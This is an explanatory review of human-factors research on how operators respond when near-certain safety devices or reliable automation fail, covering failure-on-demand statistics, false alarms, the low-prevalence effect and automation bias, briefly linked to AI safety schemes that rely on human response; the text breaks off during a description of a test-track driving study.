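# How Operators Behave When a Near-Certain Safety Device Fails

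## What it means for a trusted safety device to fail

Industrial plants, railways, aircraft and power stations depend on automatic safety devices that are idle most of the time but must work immediately when needed. Examples include a valve that shuts when a tank is too full and a brake that stops a train after it passes a red signal. Many of these devices almost never fail. There is usually an operator, a person who runs or supervises the system and has to act if the device fails. Engineers, psychologists and accident investigators have studied what operators do when this happens.

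The question also matters for artificial intelligence. Some schemes for keeping AI systems safe work only if people respond in a set way to an event that should almost never happen. At least one designer of such schemes has worried that people would panic or try again instead. How people have behaved when other near-certain protections failed is some evidence of whether they would respond as these schemes require.

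At a fuel depot, for example, a pipeline fills a storage tank, and a float switch near the top closes the inlet valve if the level rises too far. This device fails once in every 10,000 times the depot needs it. An operator in the control room has a lamp that lights if the inlet valve has failed to close, and a button that closes a different valve further up the pipe. If the device fails and the operator does nothing, the tank overflows.

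### Demands, hidden faults and shared causes

Each occasion on which the device has to work is a demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define the average probability of failure on demand as the average probability that a device cannot perform its safety function if a demand occurs. For a device that someone tests at regular intervals of length τ, they write it as

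PFD_avg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ PFD(t) dt

where PFD(t) is the probability that the device has already failed by time t after its last test. The formula takes an average because the risk climbs between tests. Just after a good test the depot's valve almost certainly works. From then on it may stick without anyone knowing. If it sticks at a small constant rate λ, PFD(t) is close to λt and the average is close to λτ/2. With a yearly test, then, an average of 1 in 10,000 describes a valve that sticks about once in 5,000 years, and the figure on the eve of the next test is nearer 2 in 10,000.

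A safety device can fail months before anyone discovers it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a component as failed in its safety glossary once it can no longer do its job, even if it isn't needed at the time. The agency also warns that a fault in a backup may stay hidden until the backup is tested or needed.

One in 10,000 is a strict standard, but real devices meet it. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* describes the four "safety integrity levels" of the international standard IEC 61508. For devices that seldom have to act, 1 in 10,000 is the boundary between level 3 and level 4, the highest. If the depot's device had to act once a year, it would fail on average once in 10,000 years, and an operator who worked there for forty years would have a 0.4% chance of seeing it fail.

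Engineers reach figures like this largely through redundancy, which means fitting several components, any one of which can do the job alone. If two valves each stick once in 100 demands, and do so independently, both would stick together once in 10,000. But if a tenth of each valve's failures come from something that disables both, such as a bad batch of seals or a technician repeating the same mistake on each, both would fail together roughly once in 900 demands.

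In a common-cause failure, a single shared cause can disable several components. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has argued with reactor owners about such failures for years. Its *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) lists design, manufacturer, testing, maintenance and environment among the possible shared causes. Analysts have often tried to show that a fault was a one-off by testing the twin component and finding that it worked. The NRC does not accept this as proof, because whatever degraded the first component, such as poor maintenance, may not have affected the second one yet.

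In good systems, nearly all the remaining failures come from common causes. The NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* estimates, from records of 1984 to 1998, that the automatic shutdown systems in that company's reactors would fail about 7 times in a million demands, with about 99% of those failures due to common causes. For Westinghouse reactors, Eide, Calley and colleagues (1999), in *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Unavailability, 1984*, estimate 22 failures in a million demands, 95% of them from common causes. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, describe a project in which countries pool their records of common-cause failures because such events are so rare.

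The operator and the device can also fail from the same cause. Rausand lists an alarm with a defined operator response among the layers that protect a plant, but he calls a layer independent only if it has no potential for common-cause failure with the others. At a Westinghouse reactor, the operator can use a manual switch to order a scram, the rapid shutdown of the reactor by inserting its control rods. Including this manual scram lowers Eide and colleagues' estimate of the probability of failure from 22 in a million to about 5 in a million, because the manual signal bypasses the electronic cards most likely to fail. The manual and automatic signals still need the same circuit breakers. The operator reduces the probability of failure less on other designs. The reduction is only 13% on one Combustion Engineering design, even though the analysts assumed an operator who fails just once in 100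 times. The NRC put it at about 55% on a General Electric design, partly because the manual signal has to pass through the same relays as the automatic one.

Operators come to depend on a safety device they trust, and wiring diagrams don't show this dependence. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, and that the skills they need to take over decay without use. Bainbridge also suggests that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. If she is right, an analyst cannot simply multiply the device's failure probability by the operator's to find the chance that both fail, because a very reliable device helps make the operator less ready to take over. However, the paper is a short argument based on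 earlier laboratory work and contains no measurements of operators facing a real failure.

### Why disbelief is reasonable at first

Suppose that the tank is nearly full and the lamp lights. Let the lamp be right 99% of the time: when the device has failed it lights in 99 cases out of 100, and when the device has worked it stays dark in 99 cases out of 100. It is tempting to conclude that the device has failed with 99% probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a very different answer:

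P(failed | lamp lit) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

When the lamp lights, the probability that the device has failed is about 1%. In a million demands, the device fails 100 times, and the lamp lights on 99 of those occasions. The device works the other 999,900 times, but the lamp still lights on 9,999 of them. False lights outnumber true ones by about a hundred to one, so an operator who first suspects a faulty lamp will nearly always be right.

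More evidence changes this quickly. The odds that the device has failed start at 1 to 9,999, and each independent report of failure multiplies them by 0.99/0.01, or 99. The middle column of the table shows how the odds change over three reports.

| Reports of failure | Probability of failure, independent reports | Probability of failure, one false report in ten from a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
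| None | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 50% | 8% |
| Three | 99% | 9% |

The right-hand column shows what happens when the reports share a cause. Suppose three lamps are each still wrong 1% of the time, but one false light in ten comes from a fault in their common power supply that lights all three at once. That fault occurs once in 1,000 demands, ten times as often as the device fails. So three lit lamps are much more likely to mean a bad power supply than a stuck valve, and a fourth lamp on the same supply would not help tell the two apart. If all the lamps took their signal from a single sensor, the second and third would add no information to the first.

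Operators need evidence from a separate source. Looking directly at the valve on the tank is more informative than adding any number of extra lamps. If someone checks the valve by eye, and that check is also right 99% of the time, finding it open raises the probability that it is open from 9% to about 91%.

However, an operator can sensibly press the button even while thinking the lamp is probably wrong. Pressing it closes the upstream valve and loses the depot some pumping time, but an overflow could cause a fire. Even if the probability of an overflow is only 1%, closing the valve is worth it whenever an overflow would do more than 100 times as much harm as the interruption.

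All these sums start from the figure of 1 in 10,000, which is itself the product of an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny probability is really giving the probability on condition that the calculation is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the theory, the model or the arithmetic is much larger than the probability it yields, the estimate is suspect. Say there is a 1% chance that the depot's safety analysis is badly wrong, and that in that case the device fails once in 10 demands. The overall probability of failure becomes

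0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

which is eleven times the official figure. One lit lamp now means a probability of about 10%, and a second independent report takes it past 90%.

Published failure estimates can rest on no observed failures. Eide and colleagues found no mechanical or electrical failures in 13,546 demands on Westinghouse trip breakers, and their estimate of 37 failures per million demands comes essentially from counting half a failure. An operator's own experience is even weaker evidence. Fifty successful demands in a row have a 99.5% chance of happening if the device fails once in 10,000 demands, and a 95% chance if it fails once in 1,000, so someone who has watched a valve close fifty times has almost no grounds for telling which failure rate it has.

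### Five responses to a failure

What operators do after a failure falls roughly into five kinds, four of them departures from the plan.

The operator may miss the lit lamp while looking at another screen, or see it without taking it in. Bainbridge mentions that a traditional remedy is to make operators log their readings, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Explaining away means treating a sign of real failure as a faulty instrument or a harmless quirk. The operator sees the lamp, decides that it is faulty again, and carries on filling. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) gives a general account of how this happens. People interpret data through a "frame", a working story about what is going on. When data do not fit, they may question the frame, replace it, or preserve it by finding a reason to discount the data. In the paper's studies of US Army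 information officers, experts were much more likely than others to ask good questions about evidence that did not fit. These were small studies of people reading scenarios, not working in a control room, so they describe the process better than they show how often it goes wrong.

An operator can reasonably doubt the lamp, as the Bayes calculation shows. This becomes explaining away when the doubt leads the operator to skip the check and dismiss the next report in the same way.

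Retrying is repeating the action or restarting the system without finding out why it failed. At the depot the operator resets the float switch, sees the valve close this time, and resumes filling. A retry may well work, if the fault comes and goes. But it leaves the cause in place, and it uses up time while the tank fills. (Some procedures do call for a second attempt, and following one of those is not retrying in this sense.)

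The operator may also abandon the procedure and improvise. Instead of pressing the button as instructed, the operator might run out to free the valve with a hammer, or send the fuel to another tank without checking that it has room. Improvising is sometimes the best thing anyone could do. Bainbridge points out that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so plants train operators to follow instructions but also rely on them to fill the gaps. An improvised action that works is still a departure from the plan, and when a scheme depends on people following the plan, a clever departure can be as damaging as a foolish one.

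The fifth response is the correct planned action, in which the operator presses the button in time and carries out the steps that follow. This is harder than it sounds on an unrehearsed branch, a course of events that the plan covers but the operators have never practised. One operator can also go through several responses in a few minutes, for example by dismissing the lamp, then resetting the switch, and pressing the button only when fuel is already on the ground.

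### What each kind of evidence can show

Accident inquiries give the fullest accounts because investigators can compare recorded data with testimony to reconstruct what an operator saw, believed and did, sometimes minute by minute. But an operator who acts in time seldom becomes the subject of an inquiry, so a collection of accidents cannot show what share of operators respond well. Investigators also know the outcome, which may make the warning signs seem more obvious than they were at the time.

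Incident reports record some of the near misses. According to the FAA (the Federal Aviation Administration), the American aviation scheme lets pilots, controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily and confidentially report any incident they took part in or saw. The NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that such schemes are valuable because the people running them can ask why a system failed or a person erred, and often get an answer. The reports are a poor guide to how often such events happen, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported, and a person who never noticed a failure cannot report it.

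In simulator studies, researchers choose a failure, present it to several trained crews, and record every action, so they can measure what share of the crews respond correctly. But crews come to a simulator expecting trouble. Bainbridge adds that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so these studies leave out some of the failures that would surprise a crew most.

Laboratory experiments give the best evidence about causes. An experimenter can randomly assign people to a reliable or an unreliable alarm, change nothing else, and compare what they do. But experimenters can't easily reproduce extreme rarity. If a device failed once in 10,000 uses and were needed every ten seconds, a participant would wait about 28 hours, on average, to see one failure. Experimenters therefore make failures far more common than in a good plant, or stage a single failure after a faultless run. The participants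 are usually volunteers with little to lose.

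## Experiments on alarms and rare signals

An alarm can sound when there is no danger (a false alarm) or stay silent when there is danger (a miss). An operator who backs up a safety device may ignore a true alarm after years of false ones, or fail to notice a danger after years of silence.

### Why most alarms are false

Designers can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold at which an alarm sounds. Suppose a gas detector in a compressor hall takes a reading every hour, or 8,760 a year, and one of those readings comes from a real leak. Leaks give higher readings than clean air, but the two ranges overlap slightly. The table shows the same detector at three thresholds. (The figures assume that both sets of readings follow bell curves of equal width, with peaks 4.65 standard deviations apart.)

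| Threshold | Leaks caught | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 88 | 1% |
| Medium | 94% | 9 | 10% |
| High | 82% | 1 | 48% |

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this kind of problem, describes a detector with two numbers. Sensitivity is how well the detector separates leaks from clean air, and the criterion is how much evidence it takes to set off the alarm. Only the criterion changes across the three rows.

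At the low threshold the detector is very good, yet only about one alarm in ninety is real, for the same reason that the depot's lamp was usually wrong. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but at the highest one here the detector misses a leak about every six years instead of once a century. An engineer worried about an explosion will usually choose the low threshold, and the operators then have to deal with the false alarms.

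Air traffic controllers' computers issue a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close together, and many of these alerts are false or a nuisance. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008) that 62% were a nuisance in American centres that handle high-altitude traffic, and 44% in those that handle traffic near airports. In West African upper airspace, 313 of the 315 conflict alerts over eleven months were false, according to *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024).

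### Crying wolf and probability matching

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker or slower response to an alarm after earlier ones have proved false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the 1970s by threatening volunteers with an electric shock, cancelling the threat, and then threatening them again. He tested whether the false alarm changed their fear and their efforts to protect themselves. In one version, the volunteers received three successive warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any point before the shock. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began.

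That timing suggests that people decide mainly on what they already think of a warning, since they act before they can learn more. If operators do the same, earlier false alarms would impair their response in the first few seconds after a new alarm. But Breznitz's volunteers had no instruments to consult, so they would have learned little by waiting.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often people answer an unreliable alarm. They gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

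Matching seems like a sensible compromise, but it does worse than either extreme done at the right time. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers every one is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random three-quarters of them is right only

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

of the time, and ignores a quarter of the real dangers. At the gas detector's low threshold, a strict matcher would answer about one alarm in ninety and so ignore nearly every leak. Nobody in the experiment faced an alarm anywhere near that bad, however, and people may well treat a gas alarm differently from a beep in a psychology laboratory. In his earlier doctoral thesis on the same research, Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, reported that the seriousness of the alarm did change how often students answered, though only modestly.

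### Compliance and reliance

An operator may trust an alarm when it sounds but not when it is silent, or the reverse. The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer therefore distinguished compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, doing nothing because it is silent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested whether the two are independent. In theory they should be, because compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on the share of silences that are safe. For the gas detector at its low threshold, those shares are about 1% and 99.9999%, so an operator has excellent reason to relax while it is silent and some reason to doubt it when it sounds.

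In practice, false alarms can damage both compliance and reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 technical report published as a journal article in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had one that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

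When the alarm was right, students with the perfect alarm responded in 0.41 seconds on average, and students with the false-alarm-prone one took 1.69 seconds. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds on the same trials. The false-alarm-prone alarm caught every failure, but students using it were slower than those with no alarm and worse at telling failures from normal readings. The alarm that missed most failures did not harm compliance, since students responded in 0.37 seconds when it sounded.

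The joystick task measured reliance, because a student who trusts a silent alarm can ignore the gauge and concentrate on the target. Before any alarm or failure in a trial, the average tracking error was 243 in the false-alarm group and 182 in the miss group, compared with 98 to 131 in the groups with a perfect alarm or none. The students who had heard many false alarms were therefore checking the gauge even when the alarm was silent, although it had never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to think of the whole device as unreliable.

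This experiment was small, with about eight students in each group, and its false-alarm-prone alarm was very unreliable. Failures occurred in half of all trials, and hearing that alarm raised the chance of a failure only to 56%. Results from other experiments differ on how widely false alarms harm performance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less when more alerts were false, but did better at their other task, and the harmful alarms were the ones that missed dangers.

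### Looking for the effect in real work

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect among working controllers. They took 497 conflict alerts from radar records at five American facilities and checked whether each alert was true, whether and how soon the aircraft changed course afterwards, and whether the aircraft lost separation, meaning they came closer than the rules allow. Of the alerts, 47% were false. But controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and their aircraft lost separation no more often.

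The share of false alarms was almost the same as in Dixon's laboratory, where 32 of the 72 alarms (44%) were false. So the false-alarm rate cannot by itself explain why only the students slowed down. A likelier explanation is that the controllers, who watch the aircraft on radar all day, already knew what was happening. Wickens and colleagues found that they often acted before the alert sounded. The students, by contrast, had to leave one task to interpret an awkward gauge.

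Ignored alerts are hard to interpret, because a controller who has already turned an aircraft has no reason to respond again. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study of American facilities, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of those alerts were very brief.

The field study compared only five facilities, which may differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. It shows that experienced people with a good independent view of the danger can put up with many false alarms. An operator whose only information about a tank comes from a lamp is in a weaker position. Operators also sometimes ignore alarms that matter, as controllers on the Washington Metro did before a fatal collision in 2009.

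### Signals that almost never come

The operator of a reliable device rarely hears an alarm or sees a failure. The closest laboratory work is on visual search, where people look through images for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

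Two changes could cause it. People may stop looking sooner, because nearly every search ends with nothing found. Or they may look at the target and demand more evidence before they call it one, which is a stricter criterion in the sense of signal detection theory. The second change is partly rational. For someone who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low, the theory's rule is to report a target only when what they see is at least β times as likely with a target present as without one, where

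β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

and p is the chance that a target is present. If both mistakes cost the same, β is 1 when half the images have a target and 99 when 1% do. In the simplest version of the theory, an observer who misses 7% of targets at even odds should then miss about half of them at 1%, and about 94% at 1 in 10,000. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30%, so they became less strict than a person who merely counts mistakes should be.

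For a safety device, as at the depot, a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm. This lowers β again, and if the harm is great enough, the operator should be as ready to act as if failures were common. An operator who has learned how rare failures are, but not how harmful it is to miss one, will miss most of them.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's criterion for reporting a target was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the rare targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time.

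The shift was larger when the experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. Cox (2026) found the same contrast in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, when he cut the share of images with a target from 80% to 20%. Among 106 people with feedback, misses rose and searches ended sooner. Among 98 people without it, misses did not reliably change and false alarms increased. Cox suggests that people without feedback may suspect they are missing targets. The depot's operator gets some feedback, since seeing that a tank has not overflowed shows that all was well, so the results with feedback are probably the better guide. But that feedback arrives minutes later, and evidence on delayed feedback is limited.

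Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, had people monitor a continuously moving display, which is closer to control-room work than searching one picture after another. People were still more likely to miss a target when targets were rare, even though there was no search to give up early. The researchers attribute the effect to a higher threshold for reacting to a target at all.

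Some misses may just be slips of the finger. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that people who press "absent" hundreds of times get into a rhythm and press it again before they can stop themselves. When people could correct their last answer, they no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. In later experiments, corrections helped only marginally when the search was hard, according to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*.

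Mitroff later found a much larger effect at lower frequencies. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, used data from about 200 million trials of *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players search X-rayed bags for forbidden items. Of the game's 78 items, 30 appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags. Players found those 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Detection fell by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency.

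That trend is not a reliable guide to a device that fails once in 10,000 demands, which is fifteen times rarer than 0.15%. People were playing for fun on their phones, and they had had the least chance to learn to recognise the rarest items. A lit lamp is also much easier to recognise than a strange object in a crowded bag.

### Inserted test signals

One remedy is to add tests so that the signal is less rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and the only one that worked was to give people short bursts in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they had found them. The bursts also increased false alarms. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection software, which adds fictitious weapons to X-rays of real luggage, notifies screeners when they have caught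 one, and identifies screeners who need retraining.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this remedy in four experiments in which students searched for letters. In the first, 10% of the 250 ordinary images had a target, and scattering 50 test images among them helped students find more of the ordinary targets without more false alarms. The benefit was seriously limited in the second experiment, where students looked for either a T or an O. When every test image contained the same letter, they got better only at finding that letter.

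In the third experiment, the tests raised the detection rate from 68% to 76%, and eye-tracking helped to explain why. People looked first at items that resembled the usual test target, but did not look at more items before giving up. The fourth experiment showed that tests could work even when the students got no feedback, which suggests that the benefit comes mostly from making a particular target seem common.

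In a plant, then, regular tests of the stuck-valve lamp may well make operators quicker to notice it, but probably would not help with a failure that looks different. Tests have another drawback when real failures are very rare. If an operator sees a hundred tests for each real failure, the natural guess is that the next signal is another test. That guess is harmless if operators respond to a test exactly as they would to a failure, but it could do great harm if they merely acknowledge a test and carry on.

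Evidence from professional work is mixed. Becker and colleagues note that airports that adopted Threat Image Projection had higher detection rates than airports that had not, though the airports may have differed in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test images did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

### Danger, expertise and broken devices

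Hardly anyone in these experiments was in danger. Breznitz's volunteers expected a shock, but most of the others risked at worst losing a small bonus or some course credit. Higher stakes might make people more careful. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews research in which the threat of an electric shock improved people's detection of signals, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that rewards weakened the low-prevalence effect. But people threatened with a shock are alert before the signal appears, whereas the depot's operator has no reason to be afraid until the lamp comes on. Acting fast under stress may also make things worse, and *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) describes the combination of speed and stress as underexplored.

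Expertise gives limited protection. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and Caruso and colleagues found no clear difference between professionals and novices. Wickens's controllers did resist the cry-wolf effect, but they were following a situation that changed every minute, so they practiced their skill constantly. An operator may never get to practice handling a failed safety valve.

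None of these experiments includes the failure of a trusted device, which is their biggest gap. The alarms make mistakes, but at a steady rate that people can learn, and the search tasks have no device to trust. Dixon and colleagues told their students in advance whether the alarm was imperfect and which kind of mistake it would make. With that warning, the students whose alarm missed most failures still caught all but 5% of the failures it missed. The depot's operator gets no such warning and may see one failure in a whole career.

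## Experiments on reliable automation that fails once

A first failure is the first time a person sees a previously faultless automatic system go wrong. To stage one, researchers let volunteers work with a system that performs perfectly, often for half an hour or more, and then make it fail without warning. Each volunteer can have only one first failure, so even a large experiment yields few. But these volunteers' situation is closer to the depot operator's than that of students whose alarm keeps making mistakes.

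### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge gave the classic reasons for expecting people to do badly when reliable automation fails. She starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails.

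Taking over requires manual skill, and more of it than usual, because operators mostly take over when something is already wrong. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the plant swings around the target. After years of watching a screen, an expert may lose this sense of timing and perform like a novice, and will also find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction.

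Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. In manually controlled plants, operators might build one by coming in fifteen to thirty minutes before they took over. An operator who has to act quickly after a sudden failure has no time for this and must decide with very little information.

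Laboratory studies from 1950 onwards found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault grows too large, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

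Most later experiments have tested the claim about watching, because people can stop checking a system within an hour but take months or years to lose skills.

### Missing what the automation misses

Psychologists use the word complacency for checking an automatic system too little. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the best-known early test, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with faults on a set of engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteer was supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. The volunteers whose system had constant reliability missed far more of these faults. Volunteers missed few when they had only the gauges to watch.

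Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) then cut the number of failures to one per session. People with several tasks were more likely to miss the failure, and they missed it more often late in the session than early on. Both results fit Bainbridge's argument and suggest that people put less effort into the automatic task because they have something else to do.

Neither experiment shows how the same people would have handled the same events without automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report on research with Kathleen Mosier and others for NASA, made that comparison. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a target centred with a joystick, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half had an automatic aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction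 on six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

On average, the students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). An analyst who multiplied the aid's failure rate by the unaided miss rate would understate the chance that the aid and the operator both fail by a factor of more than 13.

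Automation bias consists of two kinds of error. An omission error, or misplaced reliance, is failing to notice a problem because the automation did not announce it. A commission error, or misplaced compliance, is following a wrong instruction from the automation. Commission errors were even more common than omission errors in the experiment. The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and only one student followed none.

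The students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain their errors. But those who felt that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

Skitka's second study tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Adding a second person, who also had arithmetic to do as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties, made no difference to omission or commission errors. Telling students that they must verify every instruction didn't help either, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors.

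The participants were students earning course credit, and their aid went wrong twelve times in about an hour. The results show how readily people rely on an aid they know to be imperfect, but provide little evidence of how people behave when an aid that has always been right fails for the first time.

### Looking but not seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, staged a true first failure. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which valves stuck or leaked and sensors broke. The students had to diagnose each fault and order the right repair. Fourteen always worked unaided. The other 42 had an automatic aid that diagnosed the fault, and for some it also recommended actions or carried out the repair. The researchers told these 42 students that the aid was highly reliable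 but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis.

The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults over two hours and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 who faced the same fault without an aid, 13 identified it correctly.

The students had to click on each reading to see it, so the researchers knew which readings each student had checked. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to discover that the aid was wrong. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

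In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had just seen. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six had skipped a necessary reading. Four had opened all the readings but could not report them correctly, which the researchers call "looking but not seeing". Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, but he could give no clear reason for following it.

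So at most one of the eleven explained the evidence away, and the other ten never registered a contradiction. This limits the advice to seek evidence from a separate source, because a second gauge helps only an operator who takes in what it shows. Four people are too few to tell how common it is to look at information without taking it in, but the 11 students in the first experiment who checked everything and still went wrong fit the same pattern.

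The second experiment also tested whether an earlier failure makes people more careful. Half the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The table shows how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis that came at the end.

| Correct diagnoses just before the final failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

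Overall, 9 of the 44 students facing their first failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had already seen one. The early failure sharply reduced students' stated trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned, and they opened 97% of the necessary readings throughout the session, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. Earlier experiments by the same group also found that people who had met failures in training checked more carefully.

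Bainbridge had advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In this experiment, a single staged failure had a useful effect and reduced trust only modestly. But the effect only had to last about two hours, and the second failure was of the same kind as the first. As with the test images in visual search, practice with one kind of failure may not help people notice a different kind.

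Unexpectedly, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to be misled than those who had seen five. They did slightly better, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Bainbridge's argument implies that people should become less watchful the longer automation succeeds, but comparing five successes with 20 is a weak test of what happens after thousands.

We can't apply the 43% or the 20% to a real plant either. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation* that between 20% and 75% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis in earlier experiments with the same kind of task. If the share varies that much within one laboratory, it must depend heavily on details of the task and the training.

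### Drivers who saw the obstacle

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied the first failure in a moving car rather than in a laboratory. The researchers, who worked at Volvo Cars, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In the second and third experiments, 76 drivers supervised a car that seemed to drive itself almost perfectly. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later analysed these drivers' reactions moment by moment and described the set-up in detail.

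A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. The car followed another vehicle for 30 minutes at a steady distance and at up to 70 km/h. Before the drive, 16 of the drivers read instructions and the other 60 received more detailed classroom training. Both groups learned that they had to supervise the car at all times, that they could steer or brake whenever they liked, and that the car could not deal with some hazards, such as an object in the lane. They got a reminder if they looked away from the road for too long or too often. Thirty of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

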